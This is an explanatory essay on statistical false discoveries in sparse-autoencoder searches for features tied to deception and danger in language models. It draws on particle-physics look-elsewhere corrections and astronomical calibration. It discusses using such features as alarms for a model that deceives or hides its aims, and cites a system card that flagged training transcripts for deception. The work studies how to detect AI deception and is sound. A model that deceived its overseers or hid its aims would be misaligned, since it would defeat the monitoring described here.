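# False discoveries in searches of sparse-autoencoder features for deception and danger

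## What a feature search is and how it can go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into simpler parts, called features. One feature may fire on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on bugs in computer code, and another on text about lying or seizing power. AI safety researchers are interested in features tied to deception and danger because a feature that reliably fired when a model was deceiving somebody would make a good alarm. But finding one can mean searching through tens of millions of features, and a search that large can easily turn up a feature that seems to track deception or danger but doesn't. Physicists, astronomers and geneticists have faced the same problem in their own searches, and their statistical methods partly carry over to features.

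### From activations to dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These contain whatever information the model has extracted from the text so far. Reading them one neuron (one number) at a time mostly fails. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

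One likely cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. The directions overlap a little, but most concepts are absent from most text, so the overlap usually doesn't cause the model to confuse them.

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It takes the activations for one token, written as a vector $x$, and rewrites them as a sum of feature directions:

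$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature fires on this token (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant offset. The full set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the company Anthropic, and trained their SAEs to make this quantity as small as possible:

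$$\mathbb{E}\left[\;\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\;\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. The second term penalizes every feature that fires, in proportion to its strength, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The factor $\|d_i\|$ is the length of the feature's direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and stretching all the directions to compensate, without making the features any sparser.

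This objective has no term for meaning. Training finds a set of directions that can reconstruct each activation using only a few of them, and someone has to work out afterwards what each direction represents, if anything.

Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. In the largest, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

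Templeton and colleagues trained such large dictionaries to capture rare concepts. They checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature, and found that this depended largely on how often the concept appeared in the training text. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was near one over the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Even the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list all of them. This is a good reason to use a large dictionary when searching for something as specific as an AI that hides its aims. But larger dictionaries also contain more near-duplicates. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven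 in the largest.

Researchers outside the companies that own the models can now use large dictionaries too. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of open SAEs for its whole Gemma 3 family, and gave safety research as one of its purposes. Google DeepMind's download page for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, one part of the set, offers SAEs with 16,000 to a million features.

### Searching a list nobody can read

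Templeton and colleagues could not inspect millions of features one by one, so they used four methods to find interesting ones. The search for danger features began with their paper. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model they studied, is long out of date, but their methods are still recognisable in work from 2026.

The main strategy in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and the simplest, was to run the model on a prompt about the concept, pick a token, and list the features that activate most strongly there. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included a feature for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All of them fit the prompt, but only one is the feature for the bridge, and the ranking alone is not enough to prove which.

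Often the top features on such a list are worse than that and respond to punctuation or syntax. So the team also used sets of prompts, usually with only a handful in each. They kept the features that fired on every prompt about the concept and discarded any that also fired on "negative" prompts, which didn't involve the concept. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. In one case, the team also fitted a linear classifier to the feature activity on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, to see which features separated the two.

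The third method was to search near a known feature, because features whose directions point nearly the same way tend to have related meanings. For example, features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lay close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A searcher who already has one feature for secrecy can look near it for more.

The fourth method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on what the model writes next. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and computes how sensitive the gap between their scores is to small changes in the activations. Multiplying the sensitivity along a feature's direction by the feature's strength gives a quick estimate of how removing the feature would affect that gap. Templeton and colleagues tried this on a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany". A feature for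 the Los Angeles Lakers ranked in the top five by attribution, although 69 other features fired more strongly on the prompt. Over two such examples, the measured effect of removing a feature had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with firing strength.

Researchers usually rank features by how their activity varies with the behaviour of interest, using correlations, differences between class averages or a test on each feature, according to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026). But a feature can rank highly and still have little effect on the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose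 the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What the labels add

Whichever method produces the shortlist, a person then chooses from it, mostly by reading labels. A label is a short description of a feature. A language model usually writes it from the texts that activate the feature most. Templeton and colleagues found that labels made all their search methods much more effective, because each label acted something like a helpful variable name.

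Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the labelling process. They ran ten million tokens of general text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave a second language model 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long with the firing tokens marked, and asked it for a description. A scoring model then used the description to predict which passages in a mixed set made the feature fire. They estimated that writing the descriptions cost about $200 per million features.

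At that price, researchers can label every feature, but the labels vary in quality. Paulo and colleagues found that when the labelling model was given only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, it often wrote specific descriptions that fitted those examples but missed much of what else activated the feature. Giving it examples drawn evenly from weak to strong activations could instead produce descriptions too broad to be useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes naming features as the slowest stage of the work and the one where the work becomes less reliable, because a label that predicts a feature well on one body of text may fail on another.

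Karne (2026) measured this kind of failure in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Karne selected features of the model Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. When the model was given the same sentences in Serbian, these features failed to fire up to four times as often as they did for an English rewording. They failed more often in Cyrillic script than in Latin, although Serbian converts letter for letter between the two. The labels did not indicate any of this. Karne gives the example of a "deception" feature that an auditor trusts in every language but that works mainly in English.

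Labels also make it possible to search for features without using prompts. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page, part of a public directory of features, has a search box for label texts. Typing "deception" returns features whose labels match, and at that stage the label is the only evidence that they relate to deception.

### Tests, p-values and two error rates

The easiest way to see how often the four search methods might mislead is to treat a search as many statistical tests, one per feature, although none of the methods produces a p-value.

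Each test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the feature has no relation to the concept. The p-value is the chance of a match at least as strong as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that an unrelated feature would match at least this well three times in a hundred. The chance that a find is false also depends on how many of the tested features are related to the concept, so it is a mistake to read 0.03 as a 3% chance that the find is false, as people often do.

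Suppose a researcher tests 20 features for a link to lying and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05. If none of the 20 has anything to do with lying, one will still pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false discovery in a search the family-wise error rate.

Now suppose that four of the 20 features are real and the test catches all four. There is still a 56% chance that at least one of the other 16 will be falsely reported, so the family-wise error rate remains high. But averaged over many repeats of the search, only about 14% of the reported features would be false. This share is the false discovery rate (FDR), and it suits a researcher who plans to follow up every find and can tolerate a few false ones. A researcher about to announce a single deception feature should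 care more about the family-wise rate.

With larger dictionaries, a threshold of 0.05 lets through too many false positives to be useful. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the example of a researcher who searches an SAE with 32,000 features for ones that track positive or negative sentiment. He argues that the researcher might find hundreds, and that without correction most of them could be false. If none of the features had any link to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass the threshold by chance.

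### Three ways to be wrong

**Chance.** The match is a coincidence of the particular prompts. A feature that fires on half of all prompts, for reasons unrelated to lying, has one chance in 1,024 of firing on all of five prompts about lying and none of five about something else. A dictionary with a few thousand such features would contain a few of these meaningless perfect matches on average. Most features fire far less often, which makes the real odds harder to work out, but small prompt sets can still easily produce chance matches. Testing on new prompts can expose them, since a coincidence seldom repeats. Of the three errors, this is the only one that p-values and error rates address directly.

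With **a confound**, the match is real and will repeat, but the feature tracks something that merely accompanies the concept in the test data. Prompts about lying may contain more dialogue, accusations or talk of secrets than the prompts they are compared with. A feature for any of these will separate the two sets, and a larger sample from the same source will only make its p-value smaller. It helps to vary the possible confounds one at a time. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector, and it did fire on other faults such as division by zero. They concluded that it represented errors in code. Such checks are harder to design for deception, because nobody can list everything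 that tends to accompany a lie.

**A correctly identified concept can be misread as the model's own intent.** A feature may represent lying without indicating whether the model is lying. It also fires when the model reads a novel with a liar in it, or when a user asks what perjury is. The usual way of labeling features makes this mistake easy. Templeton and colleagues took their example texts from public web and book data, which included none of the user-assistant conversations Anthropic uses to fine-tune its models. A label based on such examples describes what a feature responds to in text that other people wrote. Templeton and colleagues warned about this, and distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying. They also noted that a feature for harmful AI might fire because the model is explaining that it is harmless.

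Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the same problem in a search similar to those that used prompt sets in 2024, but larger. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for a preset list of concepts, including deception, and picked out the matching features. Anthropic then used these features to flag transcripts from the model's training. Before anyone reviewed the results, the company had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. The feature had worked as labelled in those transcripts, so a stricter p-value threshold would not have removed them.

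## How the size of a search changes what counts as evidence

A stricter threshold can remove chance matches, but it can't fix a confound or a misread label. How strict it has to be depends on how many features the researcher searched. Particle physicists worked out much of the theory, because they often look for a new particle without knowing its mass.

A new particle shows up in the data as a bump, an excess of collisions near one mass. The local p-value is the chance that ordinary background would produce a bump at least this large at that mass. The global p-value is the chance that it would do so anywhere in the range searched. Physicists call the increase from the local to the global p-value the look-elsewhere effect, and they measure it with the trial factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local one. In a feature search, the local p-value applies to one feature named in advance,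 and the global p-value applies to the best match in the whole search.

Physicists usually quote p-values in sigmas. A result is n sigma if its p-value equals the probability that a normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than n standard deviations. A p-value of 0.05 is 1.645 sigma, 0.00135 is three sigma, and $2.87\times10^{-7}$ is five sigma.

The search for the Higgs boson shows how much the correction can matter. In 2012 the ATLAS collaboration, one of two large teams searching for the particle at the Large Hadron Collider, found a 5.9-sigma excess near a mass of 126 GeV, with a local p-value of $1.7\times10^{-9}$. The team had scanned masses from 110 to 600 GeV. *Observation of a new particle* (2012) gives a global significance of 5.1 sigma over that range, or a p-value of $1.7\times10^{-7}$, so the trial factor was 100. For the same excess, the global significance was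 5.3 sigma over the range from 110 to 150 GeV, roughly what earlier searches had left open, and the trial factor was about a third as large.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, attribute the effect to researchers comparing the best of many scores with the distribution of a single score. If researchers instead compared it with the best scores from equally wide searches of pure background, they would need no further correction.

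### Where five sigma came from

Physicists conventionally require five sigma before they claim a discovery. The threshold goes back to Rosenfeld's *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?* (1968), written when physicists found particles as bumps in histograms and many of the bumps later disappeared. Rosenfeld estimated how many chances they had to mistake a statistical fluctuation for a particle. Laboratories were calculating about 35 million particle masses a year and plotting about 2,500 in each histogram, which made roughly 15,000 histograms. He allowed for ten places in each where this mistake could happen, and concluded that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year.

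A four-sigma fluctuation happens about once in 32,000 tries. With 100,000 potential bumps a year, physicists should have expected several of them every year, and hundreds of three-sigma ones, without any new particles. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma, and told experimenters that anything smaller was only a reason to repeat the experiment. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) calculate in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that, at the same rate, a five-sigma fluke occurs about once in 35 years.

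Rosenfeld's count did not include the effect of trying different selections of the events. Physicists who saw a bump often did this to make it clearer, and he said that with "a little enthusiasm" it could turn two or three sigma into four or five.

Five sigma began as a rough correction for the size of one field's search in the 1960s. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), many physicists who use it don't know this. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) argues against using one threshold for everything and suggests a graded set, from three sigma for a process that theory already predicts to more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. The suggested threshold for gravitational waves is seven, partly because they can arrive at any time and in many forms.

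Caution about smaller bumps is still justified. ATLAS and CMS, the other large team at the LHC, both saw an excess near 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma, but it went away with more data (*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics*, 2019). However, there is no particular reason to use five sigma as the threshold in a feature search. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has 34 million features, which is 340 times the number of places to look that Rosenfeld counted in a year of particle physics.

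### Correcting for 34 million features

Suppose a researcher computes a p-value for each of $N$ features and accepts every feature whose p-value is at most $t$. An unrelated feature passes with probability $t$. The chance that at least one unrelated feature passes cannot be larger than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one false discovery}) \le N t$$

The Bonferroni correction sets $t = \alpha/N$, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$. It requires each p-value to be valid, but it makes no assumption about how the features depend on each other, because the sum is an upper limit however much the events overlap.

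If the tests are independent, the exact answer is available. All $N$ unrelated features fail with probability $(1-t)^N$, so the researcher can solve $1-(1-t)^N = \alpha$:

$$t = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

For 34 million features and a 5% family-wise error rate, the Šidák correction sets the p-value threshold at $1.51\times10^{-9}$, compared with $1.47\times10^{-9}$ for Bonferroni. This slightly looser threshold is too small a gain to justify assuming that the tests are independent.

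The table shows how many of 34 million unrelated features would pass various thresholds.

| Threshold | Local p-value | Average number passing by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 sigma | 0.05 | 1.7 million |
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | 46,000 |
| 4 sigma | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 1,100 |
| 5 sigma | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | 10 |
| 5.9 sigma (Bonferroni, 5%) | $1.5\times10^{-9}$ | 0.05 |

A search of this size is almost certain to produce a five-sigma match even if the dictionary contains no deception features. If it contains ten and all of them pass the five-sigma threshold, about half of the reported features will still be false. Keeping the family-wise error rate to 5% requires about as much local evidence for the best feature as ATLAS had for the Higgs boson.

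Enkhbayar lists four common ways of validating features: reading their top examples, scoring their labels, intervening on them and correlating them with a task. None of them includes a correction of this kind.

### Allowing a fixed share of false finds

Bonferroni can be too strict for a researcher who wants a list of leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

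$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha,$$

and reports the first $k$ features. The idea is that a threshold of $p_{(k)}$ lets through at most $N p_{(k)}$ unrelated features on average. If $k$ features pass, the estimated false share is $N p_{(k)}/k$, and the procedure picks the loosest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

To see why it works, take one unrelated feature $i$. If the procedure reports $R$ features in total and feature $i$ is among them, feature $i$ adds $1/R$ to the false share. Let $R_i$ be the number of features that the procedure would report if $p_i$ were zero. Whenever the procedure reports feature $i$, $R$ equals $R_i$, and $R_i$ depends only on the other p-values. With independent tests, $p_i$ falls below $\alpha R_i/N$ with probability $\alpha R_i/N$. The average contribution is then

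$$\frac{\alpha R_i}{N}\times\frac{1}{R_i} = \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

Adding this up over all the unrelated features gives at most $\alpha$.

Benjamini and Yekutieli later proved that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score on one unrelated feature must not make high scores elsewhere less likely. Grosso and colleagues note that genetic studies meet this condition because neighbouring variants tend to occur together. SAE features may not meet it, because although near-duplicates often fire together, features also compete. When a "San Francisco" feature splits into eleven, one may fire in place of another, which makes their scores negatively related.

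The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any dependence at all. Divide the interval from 0 to $\alpha$ into $N$ steps of width $\alpha/N$. The p-value of an unrelated feature lands in step $j$ with probability $\alpha/N$. The original procedure can then report the feature only if it reports at least $j$ features altogether, so the feature adds at most $1/j$ to the false share. Over all steps, its average contribution is at most

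$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right).$$

The sum in brackets is about 17.9 for 34 million features. Dividing every threshold by it restores the guarantee.

These procedures help more when more features are real. If 1,000 features qualify, the threshold at 5% falls to about 4.7 sigma for Benjamini-Hochberg and 5.2 for Benjamini-Yekutieli. If ten qualify, Benjamini-Hochberg requires 5.5 sigma, and if only one does, it requires 5.9, the same as Bonferroni. A broad concept such as sentiment may have hundreds of features, but a search for a feature that fires only when a model hides its aims would probably gain very little from these procedures.

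Grosso and colleagues simulated a search of 50 groups of collisions, ten of which contained a signal. Using the Bonferroni correction, they detected 3.4 of the ten on average and flagged at least one group without a signal in 4% of runs. Using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, they detected 4.9 on average, but flagged at least one group without a signal in 22% of runs.

The false discovery rate applies to the whole list of reported features. If a researcher reports 1,000 features at a false discovery rate of 5% and then picks out the one with the most alarming label, the chance that this feature is a false discovery could be much higher than 5%.

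### What correction costs in data

For a real effect, the number of sigmas grows with the square root of the amount of data. Rosenfeld reassured experimenters that doubling the data should raise a real three-sigma peak to about 4.25 sigma. By the same rule, going from 1.645 to 5.9 sigma takes $(5.9/1.645)^2 \approx 13$ times as much data.

Suppose a feature fires in 10% of transcripts in which a model deceives somebody and in 2% of honest ones. Its expected score reaches 1.645 sigma with about 50 transcripts of each kind, and 5.9 sigma with about 620 of each, roughly 13 times as many. But a feature whose expected score equals the threshold passes only half the time. Passing nine times in ten takes more transcripts at either threshold, and the higher threshold then requires about six times as many as the lower one.

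Correcting for the number of features searched is easy for a concept like French or computer code, where a researcher can collect thousands of examples in minutes. Enlarging the dictionary from one million to 34 million features raises the Bonferroni threshold from 5.3 to 5.9 sigma, which takes only about a quarter more data. Correction is difficult when each example has to be a confirmed case of a model deceiving someone.

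With very few prompts, no feature can reach a p-value below $1.5\times10^{-9}$. Suppose a feature fires on all of five prompts about lying and none of five others. There are 252 ways to divide ten prompts into two groups of five, and only one puts all five prompts the feature fires on in the lying group. The p-value is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004, which is the lowest any feature could get on those prompts. To get below $1.5\times10^{-9}$ with two groups of equal size, a feature would have to separate at least 17 prompts about lying from 17 others without error.

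Very small p-values from large datasets may be inaccurate. Lyons reports that statisticians doubt whether standard distributions describe real data as far out as five sigma. This is less of a problem in physics, because counts of collisions often follow a known distribution. But feature activity is zero on most tokens and occasionally large, so a p-value of $10^{-9}$ from an ordinary t-test may be badly wrong. Researchers can avoid relying on the extreme tail by rerunning the search a few hundred times with shuffled labels, since they only need to know whether the global p-value is near 0.05.

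Transcripts can also fail to be independent. If the 620 deceptive transcripts are 155 scenarios with four near-copies of each, and the honest ones are built the same way, the true uncertainty is about twice the calculated one, so a reported 5.9 sigma should be about three. Lyons gives the same warning about physics, where a five-sigma result is only 2.5 sigma if the uncertainty was underestimated by a factor of two, and the correct p-value is about 20,000 times larger.

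Even a correct p-value becomes less informative as data accumulates. Lyons illustrates this with a counting experiment in which one event is expected from background alone and ten if a new particle exists. Observing ten events is a 5.2-sigma departure from background and strongly favours the particle. With ten times the data, the expected counts are ten and 100. Observing 31 events is then a 5.3-sigma departure from background, but that count is about 100 million times more likely under background alone than if the particle exists.

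If a feature fires in 1.2% of 250,000 deceptive transcripts and 1.0% of 250,000 honest ones, the difference is almost seven sigma. It would easily remain significant after correction for 34 million tests, yet the feature would be nearly useless as an alarm. A slight difference in topic or length between the two groups could produce a gap that small. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) says that, once the look-elsewhere effect is accounted for, physicists should start to worry more about hidden errors than about chance at a level closer to three sigma than to five. Likewise, a researcher whose feature has a small global p-value will learn more from prompts that separate deception from confounds such as topic and length than from more transcripts of the same kind.

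### Filtering with a handful of prompts

When a search keeps only the features that fire on every prompt about a concept, the number that pass by chance is easy to estimate. Suppose a dictionary has 34 million features, each firing independently and at random on 1% of prompts. A given feature has a $0.01^3$, or one in a million, chance of firing on all three prompts in a set of three, so about 34 features will pass by chance on average. That average falls to 0.34 with four prompts and 0.0034 with five.

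The estimate that five prompts are enough is sensitive to its assumptions about firing rates, which vary enormously. The features that fire most often produce nearly all the chance matches. If just 10,000 of the 34 million features fire on half of all prompts, about 310 of those will fire on all five prompts by chance. Requiring that a feature also not fire on five negative prompts would cut the 310 to about ten.

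The prompts also have to be independent, and five prompts about lying written by one person rarely are. A feature for something they all contain, such as dialogue, will pass however many similar prompts the researcher adds. The features don't have to be independent for the average of 34 to hold. Dependence between them only changes how the chance matches are spread across searches, so that many searches have none and others have a cluster.

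### Counting tests when features overlap

The Bonferroni correction counts every feature as a separate test, which is often too many. Leaving out the features that never fire cuts the 34-million-feature dictionary to 12 million and lowers the threshold from 5.9 to about 5.8 sigma. A search can also leave out features that fire very rarely. If a feature fires in only three transcripts of a balanced set, all three will be deceptive by chance about one time in eight, so the feature could never pass a strict threshold.

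Filtering features by firing rate can remove a large share of the tests in small dictionaries as well. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports on four dictionaries of 6,144 or 8,192 features, trained on small language models. Only 1,248 to 3,772 features in each had a firing rate in the range chosen for testing. Such a filter is safe if the researcher sets it without using the labels. Dropping features because they scored badly on deception, and then correcting only for the rest, would make the correction too weak, because the dropped features were also tested.

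Duplicates lower the count further. Two identical features always pass or fail together, so they amount to one test. If each of the 12 million live features had ten copies among the others, as in the San Francisco example, the effective number of tests would be about 1.1 million and the threshold 5.3 sigma. Even this extreme case saves only about a fifth of the data that 34 million tests would require. The bigger danger is that when one feature matches by chance, its ten copies can match too, so a single coincidence looks like strong corroboration from eleven features with similar labels.

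Physicists have a neat way to find the effective number of tests when they scan a continuous range. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, built it on earlier work by the statistician Robert Davies. Let $q(m)$ be the test score at mass $m$, equal to the square of the number of sigmas there. As $m$ increases, $q$ traces a wavy curve. For the highest point to exceed some level $c$, the curve must either start above $c$ or cross it going upwards at least once. The global p-value is therefore at most

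$$P(q(m) > c) + \langle N(c)\rangle,$$

where the first term is the local p-value at the start of the range and $\langle N(c)\rangle$ is the average number of upward crossings in data with no signal.

Crossings at five sigma are so rare that counting them directly would take around ten million simulations. But crossings of a low level $c_0$ are common, and theory gives the rate at which they thin out:

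$$\langle N(c)\rangle = \langle N(c_0)\rangle\, e^{-(c-c_0)/2}$$

This is the formula for a search with one unknown signal strength. A physicist can count crossings at a low level in about 100 simulations and calculate the rest.

In their example, Gross and Vitells searched for a bump of unknown position in a mass range from 0 to 120. With $c_0 = 0.5$, they counted 4.34 crossings per simulation on average. That corresponds to 5.58 effectively independent regions, although the curve has infinitely many points. If $\mathcal{N}$ is this effective number and $Z$ the local significance in sigmas, then

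$$\text{trial factor} \approx 1 + \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\mathcal{N} Z.$$

In their example, the trial factor is about 22 at three sigma and 36 at five. It grows with significance because the physicist also adjusts the bump's position within each region to get the best fit. About a million simulations confirmed that the limit is very accurate for large bumps. The factor's growth helps explain a disagreement about the Higgs. Zhang and colleagues put its trial factor at about 26, calibrated at three sigma, whereas ATLAS's factor of 100 applies at 5.9 sigma.

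The method doesn't carry over directly to a dictionary. It needs neighbouring points to have similar scores, so that the scores form a smooth curve, but features have no such order. Feature 4,017 and feature 4,018 may represent a city and a punctuation mark, and renumbering the dictionary would change the number of crossings without changing the search. The formula also assumes a particular distribution of scores, which sparse features may not follow. Grosso and colleagues show that when the points are independent, extrapolating from a low level to about three sigma gives a trial factor about twice the true one, which makes the method worse than Bonferroni.

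In practice, a researcher searching a sparse-autoencoder dictionary can either accept that the Bonferroni correction is slightly too strict or measure the distribution of the best score by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the search. The shuffling method automatically accounts for overlaps between features.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

A trial factor also depends on what the researcher counts as part of the search, and physicists disagree about that. Grosso and colleagues describe how the answer changes with a person's position. A graduate student may count only the masses in a single analysis, the head of a research programme every analysis in it, and the director of the laboratory every analysis at every experiment. A three-sigma bump that excites the student may therefore be unremarkable to the director.

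Lyons considers it illogical to penalise an experiment that measures a single quantity just because other searches are enormous. Other people can also check a narrow definition. But the false bumps that worried Rosenfeld came from the output of the whole field, and no correction to a single histogram would have accounted for them. Physicists usually correct for one analysis and rely on the five-sigma margin to account for everything else.

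Grosso and colleagues want a stricter rule, under which a new particle must reach five sigma after correction for the size of the search within one analysis. The CMS evidence for the Higgs in 2012 would not have met this rule. Zhang and colleagues report that it was 5.0 sigma before the correction (locally) and 4.6 after it (globally). It would have needed about 5.5 sigma locally to pass.

Even the range of a single scan is debatable. Experiments at an earlier collider had already ruled out Higgs masses below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence, so a physicist could start the scan there and get a smaller trial factor. Grosso and colleagues favour including the excluded masses, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong bump had appeared there. The same reasoning suggests that a search for features should count every place where the researcher would have reported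 a match.

Under that rule, the layers of a model usually count. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the features that represent a concept in images, runs separately at each layer and doesn't specify how to choose between them. Someone who ran it on 30 layers and kept the best result would have searched 30 dictionaries. Dictionaries of different sizes also count, though the largest contributes most of the tests. Adding Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries of one and four million features to their dictionary of 34 million increases the number of tests by only 15%.

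Trying several prompt sets also makes a search larger, which is easy to overlook. A researcher who tries ten versions of the prompts and reports the cleanest result has run up to ten searches. Adding prompts until a feature passes the threshold is a related problem, which physicists call "look-elsewhen". Grosso and colleagues find that it makes little difference at a five-sigma threshold, but it can matter at looser ones.

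The number of concepts searched is the hardest part of the count to settle. A researcher who looks for lying, secrecy, manipulation and power-seeking, and would have reported a match for any of them as a danger feature, should count all four. If the researcher needs a detector for lying and would have reported the result of that search whatever it was, they can fairly argue for counting one.

When data is plentiful, a generous count of the tests is easy to correct for. Testing 34 million features at each of 30 layers, with ten prompt sets and ten concepts, makes about 100 billion tests. The Bonferroni threshold rises from 5.9 sigma for a single pass over 34 million features to 7.1 sigma, so detecting the same effect takes about 45% more data. Multiplying the count by another ten to allow for unpublished searches would raise the data needed by only another 9%. A handful of prompts is too little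 data to meet these thresholds.

Nobody knows how many searches go unpublished, so any correction for them is a guess. It is better to name one feature in advance and test it on fresh text, because that test has a trial factor of one however many searches came before it. The test has to use the same feature and make the same claim about it. In 1968 Rosenfeld described the history of a supposed particle called the kappa. Physicists had reported five impressive bumps at its mass, and every experiment that set out to confirm one of them failed. The larger follow-up experiments often then reported the kappa in a different type of collision, so the claim persisted. Two teams that find "deception features" in different layers, with different prompts, may have the same problem, since each ran its own search and neither tested the other's result.

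## How physics and astronomy measure their false alarms

Every threshold in the previous section depends on knowing how often a strong match turns up when there is nothing to find. Physicists and astronomers often measure that rate instead of assuming it. They take data that cannot contain the signal, or rearrange real data to destroy any signal in it, and run the same search on it. Anything the search finds in this data, called a null control, is a false alarm.

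### Calibrating a telescope's camera

Astronomers do a simple version of this whenever they calibrate a camera, because a camera produces a count for every pixel even in complete darkness. *Commissioning and improvements of the instrumentation and launch of the scientific exploitation* (2020), which describes a small Italian observatory, gives the raw count of a pixel as

$$s = B + tD + tGI + N$$

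Here $B$ is a fixed offset from the electronics, $D$ is the dark current (charge that heat releases in the pixel each second), $G$ is the pixel's sensitivity, $I$ is the light that reaches it, $t$ is the exposure time and $N$ is random noise. Astronomers want to know $I$, so they take separate frames to measure $B$, $D$ and $G$.

A bias frame has an exposure time of zero, so it contains only the offset and the noise. A dark frame is a long exposure with the shutter closed, so it also contains the dark current. A flat frame is a picture of an evenly lit surface. Once the astronomer has subtracted the offset and dark current from it, any remaining differences between pixels are differences in sensitivity. *Building a scalable global data processing pipeline for large astronomical photometric datasets* (2015) describes correcting a real image by first subtracting the bias and the dark current,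 then adjusting for each pixel's sensitivity.

Suppose a pixel reads 1,300 counts after 100 seconds. The bias frames show an offset of 300, and the dark frames show two counts of dark current per second, or 200 in total. That leaves 800 counts from light. If the flat shows that this pixel is 80% as sensitive as the average pixel, the corrected value is 1,000.

A hot pixel has a much higher dark current than its neighbours, so it can look like a faint star in a raw image. Subtracting a dark frame usually removes this false signal. For *The Hubble Deep Field South*, a very long exposure of one patch of sky, astronomers combined 285 bias exposures and used 14 recent dark exposures to find pixels more than five sigma from the mean. Several hundred hot pixels still remained in each image, and the team masked them, leaving them out of the final picture.

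Calibration also goes out of date. *Precise Radial Velocities* (2025), which covers instruments that detect planets from the motion of their stars, recommends taking new flat-field frames every day and new dark frames every month, since hot pixels change slowly.

### Rerunning the whole search on simulated data

Particle physicists can't block new particles from reaching their detectors, so they simulate data without them. Grosso and colleagues recount an early example from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture. G. Lynch's program GAME generated a hundred histograms by adding random fluctuations to a smooth curve fitted to an experimenter's histogram, then mixed in the real one. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

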